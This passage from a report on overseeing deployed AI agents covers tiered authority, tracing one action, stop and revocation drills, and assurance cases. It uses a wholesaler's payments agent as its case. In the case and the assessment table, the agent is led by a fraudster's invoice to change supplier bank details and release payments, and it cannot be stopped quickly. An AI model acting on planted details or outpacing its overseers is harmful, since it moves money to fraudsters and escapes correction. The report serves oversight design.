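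Authority is graduated, meaning it varies with the action. In the autonomous tier, the agent acts without review. In the advisory tier, it may propose an action, but a person must approve it. In the prohibited tier, it may never take the action, whatever its instructions. The hospital agent may read charts without review and draft discharge instructions for a clinician to approve, but it may never sign a discharge order or send instructions to a patient.

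Tiers of autonomy work better than a single level for the whole agent, because one agent can take both trivial and grave actions. The tiers need to specify conditions as well as action names, because the same tool can be used for actions that belong in different tiers. For example, an agent could release a €900 payment to an established supplier autonomously, but its role in releasing €14,000 should be advisory.

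A tier also limits the agent only as far as it is enforced. Arora and colleagues expect teams to spread the policy across prompts, tool definitions, policy engines and monitors. The wholesaler should note beside each line where it is enforced, and treat any prohibition that exists only in a prompt as missing. The two documents drew on advice from two senior practitioners, and nobody has yet tested either document on real systems.

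The policy should then name the people who hold each power. For the payments agent, these are the finance manager, a deputy and an auditor from outside the payments team.

### Following one payment from end to end

A company can have all the right controls, but they may not work together. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, propose tracing a single consequential act through seven stages, which they call an action path. A company can do this for each type of action before deployment, and for a particular action after something goes wrong. The table applies the seven stages to the wholesaler's €8,400 payment to a fraudster.

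| Stage | Question | What the wholesaler finds |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | Who authorised what, and until when? | The finance manager allowed matched invoices up to €10,000, to accounts on file, with no end date |
| Action | Which step carried the consequence? | The transfer at 11:20, made possible by the new bank details at 11:00 |
| Trace | What evidence connects the request to the effect? | A full log entry, which matches the bank's record |
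| Checkpoint | Where could someone still stop it? | At 11:00, on a screen that did not show the old account number |
| Validation | What independent evidence supported it? | None |
| Recovery | What can anyone repair, and how fast? | The company can ask the bank to trace the money |
| Contestation | How can an affected person challenge it? | The supplier can phone, but has no reference number and no named contact |

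At the validation stage, the gate compared the account number on the invoice with the one in the supplier file, and they matched. But the number in the file had come from the same invoice twenty minutes earlier, so the gate was comparing the fraudster's account number with itself. Calling the supplier on a phone number the company already had would have been an independent check.

Another simple control at the last stage would be to automatically notify a supplier's old contact address whenever its bank details change. The real supplier had never dealt with the agent and did not know anything was wrong until its payment failed to arrive. If the wholesaler had sent such a notice, the supplier might have objected on Monday. With a hold on payments to changed accounts, the objection could have arrived in time.

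Shi and DiFranzo used similar categories to examine 63 public sources on agents, of which 46 were research papers and the rest mostly technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks. Of these sources, 40 clearly described the agent's tools and 37 its traces. Only 6 clearly described where checkpoints sat, 4 an independent validator, 2 recovery and 1 a way to contest an action. Most of the others mentioned such controls but left out important details, such as whether a human review came before or after the action.

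These figures cover only what the sources describe, so the systems may have other controls. Shi and DiFranzo also chose sources rich in technical detail, and one person did the main coding. Researchers have little reason to discuss complaints procedures in their papers. Still, a buyer using public documentation could probably complete only the first three rows of the table above, and would have to ask the vendor or run a test to fill in the rest.

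### Exercising each power

Shi and DiFranzo suggest that researchers distinguish between controls that are documented, controls observed during an action, and controls that changed an outcome. A drill should aim for a changed outcome. The wholesaler could run its drills on a copy of the system, connected to a simulated bank that sometimes responds slowly, while simulating the month's busiest payment run. The finance manager should be away, and the staff on duty should not know what time the drill will start.

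- For refusal, submit a €14,000 invoice, then the same invoice in two halves.
- For revocation, withdraw an approval while the transfer is waiting in the queue.
- For interruption, make the agent queue wrong transfers, and start the clock when the first one enters the queue.
- For escalation, send the deputy a request with new bank details and see whether the screen shows enough to decide.
- For auditing, give an outsider the log and ask who authorised one particular payment.

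INFORMS likewise recommends measuring how long it takes to stop a misbehaving agent, not only whether anyone can.

A few successful drills are weak evidence that a stop is reliable. A stop that fails 26% of the time would still pass ten drills in a row about once in twenty attempts. To rule out a failure rate above 5% with 95% confidence, the company would need 59 successes in a row. It can test an automatic gate that many times overnight, but it cannot run 59 surprise drills on its deputy. This favours designs that rely mainly on the gate or the queue to stop the action, with people deciding what happens next.

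There is little good evidence on how many organisations have tested their shutdown or incident plans. INFORMS describes documented kill switches that nobody has tested under realistic conditions, but gives no figures. Arora and colleagues cite the 2025 AI Agent Index, in which 25 of 30 deployed agents disclosed no internal safety evaluation and 23 had no third-party testing. That index covers the products' developers, not the companies that use them, and a developer may test without publishing the results. Surveys from companies that sell agent controls need particular care because alarming results help sales. Readers should check who answered and whether "tested" meant a live drill or a discussion of a written plan.

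### Linking a claim of control to evidence

An assurance case is an argument that a system has a stated property under stated conditions. Engineers use assurance cases for railways and nuclear plants. Each case contains a claim, the evidence for it, the reasoning that connects the two, and the assumptions the reasoning depends on. This structure lets a reviewer challenge a specific step instead of judging a set of test results as a whole.

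"We can stop the agent" is too vague to support or refute. Sahoo and Shenk's model concerns government control of computing infrastructure, but their way of specifying control works for an ordinary company too. A claim should state which power it covers, over what, by what deadline, how long the effect must last, which failures it must survive and what counts as independent evidence. For the wholesaler, it could read:

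> The finance manager or the deputy can block all of the agent's outgoing transfers within five minutes of the first wrong one entering the queue. No transfer leaves until a named manager authorises a restart. This holds even if the finance manager is away and the agent's server does not respond. The bank's own list of transfers is the evidence.

The argument then divides the claim into parts that staff can check. Monitoring must detect the problem, someone with authority must be on duty, the stop must block the queue, and nothing may restart the agent. Timed drills provide evidence for all four. The claim also assumes that the agent has no other route to the bank. A drill cannot establish that, so the evidence must come from the inventory and from comparing the company's log with the bank's list.

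Two of Sahoo and Shenk's conditions are easy to overlook. First, the system must survive failures that happen together. Testing each failure separately does not show this, so the drill needs an absent manager and an unresponsive server at the same time. Second, a backup must be independent of whatever it backs up. If the deputy's stop button uses the same login service as the agent's server, one outage could disable both.

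The case should include evidence against the claim. If stopping the agent takes six minutes in a drill, the company must either make the stop faster or change the claim. A six-minute stop is too slow for a queue that holds transfers for five minutes.

### The payments agent, assessed

The table gives a completed assessment using only illustrative figures. In the interruption drill, the agent queued a wrong transfer every 30 seconds, and the queue held each one for five minutes.

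| | Preparing a transfer | Releasing a transfer | Changing a supplier's bank details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment point | None at the bank | The bank accepts the transfer | The bank accepts the first payment to the new account |
| Refusal | Gate rejected 20 of 20 invoices with no order | Gate blocked 20 of 20 payments over the limit or to accounts not on file | No gate; the agent made 3 of 5 false changes |
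| Revocation | Agent lost access to drafts within a minute | Bank rejected the withdrawn credential at once | Staff could not remove write access without also ending invoice matching |
| Interruption | Agent halted; drafts stayed where they were | Stop took 6 minutes 10 seconds; 3 transfers left | Agent halted, but the false details stayed in the file |
| Escalation | Agent flagged 9 of 10 unclear invoices | Deputy answered 5 of 6 requests; the sixth stayed on hold | 2 of 5 requests reached an employee, who approved one |
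| Auditing | Log showed every draft | Log and bank agreed on all 43 transfers | Log omitted the old account number |
| Drill result | Passed | Failed on interruption | Failed on all five |
| Decision | Widen: prepare transfers of any amount | Narrow: a person releases every transfer until a repeat drill succeeds | Withdraw: give the agent read-only access to the file |

The agent missed one unclear invoice while preparing transfers. The company can accept that because a draft moves no money and someone will see it again before release.

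The stop was slow mainly because the deputy spent 5 minutes 10 seconds finding someone at the vendor who could order the halt. Monitoring took 40 seconds to raise the alarm, and the command took 20 seconds to reach the queue. Giving the deputy the right to order the halt might cut the decision to 90 seconds and the total to two and a half minutes, well within the hold, but only a repeat drill can confirm this.

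The release gate is less safe than its own column suggests. It blocked all 20 payments to accounts not on file, but after a false change the fraudster's account is on file. The gate's protection therefore depends on fixing the weakness shown in the third column. This is the main reason to withdraw write access immediately instead of waiting for a better approval screen.

### Widening, narrowing and repeating

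Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) say an agent should earn autonomy, and recommend relaxing approval requirements as it shows that it is reliable. Their report, a companion to the 2026 Singapore Consensus on AI safety research priorities, also cites guidance from Amazon's cloud business under which a system automatically loses autonomy after a security event.

Good performance on one action is evidence only about that action. A year of accurate drafts shows that the agent matches invoices well, but not whether anyone can stop it from releasing a payment. The wholesaler should therefore extend the agent's autonomy one action at a time. After a successful repeat drill, it could let the agent release payments of up to €2,000, then raise the limit if the next few months go well. One manager should be able to reduce that autonomy immediately, on suspicion alone.

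Arora and colleagues would require an organisation to test every tier boundary and escalation condition, as well as accuracy, after a model upgrade. Small changes to permissions deserve the same attention. INFORMS warns of "autonomy creep", in which a permission added for one workflow becomes available for every task the agent handles.

The wholesaler's contract should require the vendor to announce changes in advance. If a change arrives before staff can repeat the drills, the agent can go back to preparing transfers for a person to release. Retiring an agent also requires a check. Bengio and colleagues leave retirement to future work but list what it involves, including revoking credentials, ending subagents and background tasks, and preserving audit evidence.

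### What law and official guidance add

The main binding duty is Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them, override their output and stop them. It does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the act, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I.

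Systems in use before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. A company that relies on the exemption will need a record of any design changes, which the repeated assessments would provide.

Article 14 probably will not cover the payments agent. *AI Agents Under EU Law* lists an agent that processes invoices and triggers payments as high-risk only if it assesses creditworthiness. Article 14 could apply if the wholesaler later let the agent decide which individual customers may buy on credit. Data protection law applies to the personal data in invoices either way.

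The European Commission published draft guidelines on high-risk classification on 19 May 2026. According to Simon, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *AI Act Update*, the guidelines are not strictly binding but will influence how regulators classify systems. The AI Act's recitals, which explain its articles without creating duties of their own, can help with the fourth step of the procedure. One recital, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, calls for overseers with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and for built-in limits that the system cannot override.

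The Singapore Consensus is advice from more than 100 contributors in 13 countries. Its companion report sets out ten principles for managing agents, including least privilege, interruptibility and human oversight. The most useful addition to the wholesaler's procedure is the division of labour. For interruptibility, the developer builds a stop that works outside the agent's reasoning, the company using the agent decides when to use it, and whoever controls the environment where the agent runs is responsible for reversing its effects. Bengio and colleagues call their findings exploratory and note that practice is much less mature for groups of agents than for single agents.

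Australia's Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) announced its *Agentic AI addendum to the AI technical standard for Australian Government* in June 2026. The addendum describes itself as best-practice guidance that federal agencies are "expected to apply", but some of its criteria are worded as mandatory. Agencies "must" assign a person to be accountable for an agent's decisions and must maintain human oversight, which the DTA says includes processes for human intervention in irreversible or high-risk actions. They must also test agents against unexpected situations and monitor them continuously. However, the addendum says only that agencies "should" maintain approval before an agent uses a high-impact tool.

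None of these rules currently apply to a private wholesaler's ordinary payments. Where they do apply, they mostly require an organisation to have a means of control. They do not specify how quickly a stop must work, so the organisation has to derive the time limit from its own commitment points.

### What an assessment costs

Assessments take staff away from other work. If the wholesaler's first assessment takes 12 staff days and each of four repeats that year takes two, the total cost at €400 a day is €8,000. Preventing a single €8,400 payment to a fraudster would barely cover this. But the repeated fraud described earlier would cost €504,000, so the assessments would also pay for themselves if they cut the yearly chance of such a loss by 1.6 percentage points.

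These figures are also illustrative, and nobody knows the true reduction in risk. They leave out harms that money cannot repair, such as the release of patients' records, and a company should be willing to spend much more to prevent those. But a burdensome procedure can turn into paperwork that staff complete without running the drills.

The assessment should therefore focus on where the agent can cause irreversible effects. An agent that only sorts incoming mail into folders may need little more than an entry in the inventory and a check that it cannot delete or send anything. Removing a permission often takes less work than testing the controls around it. Read-only access to the supplier file would prevent the agent from making false changes, and staff could confirm that restriction in minutes. A company that lacks the resources to test its stop command can still let the agent prepare payments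 and have a person release them.
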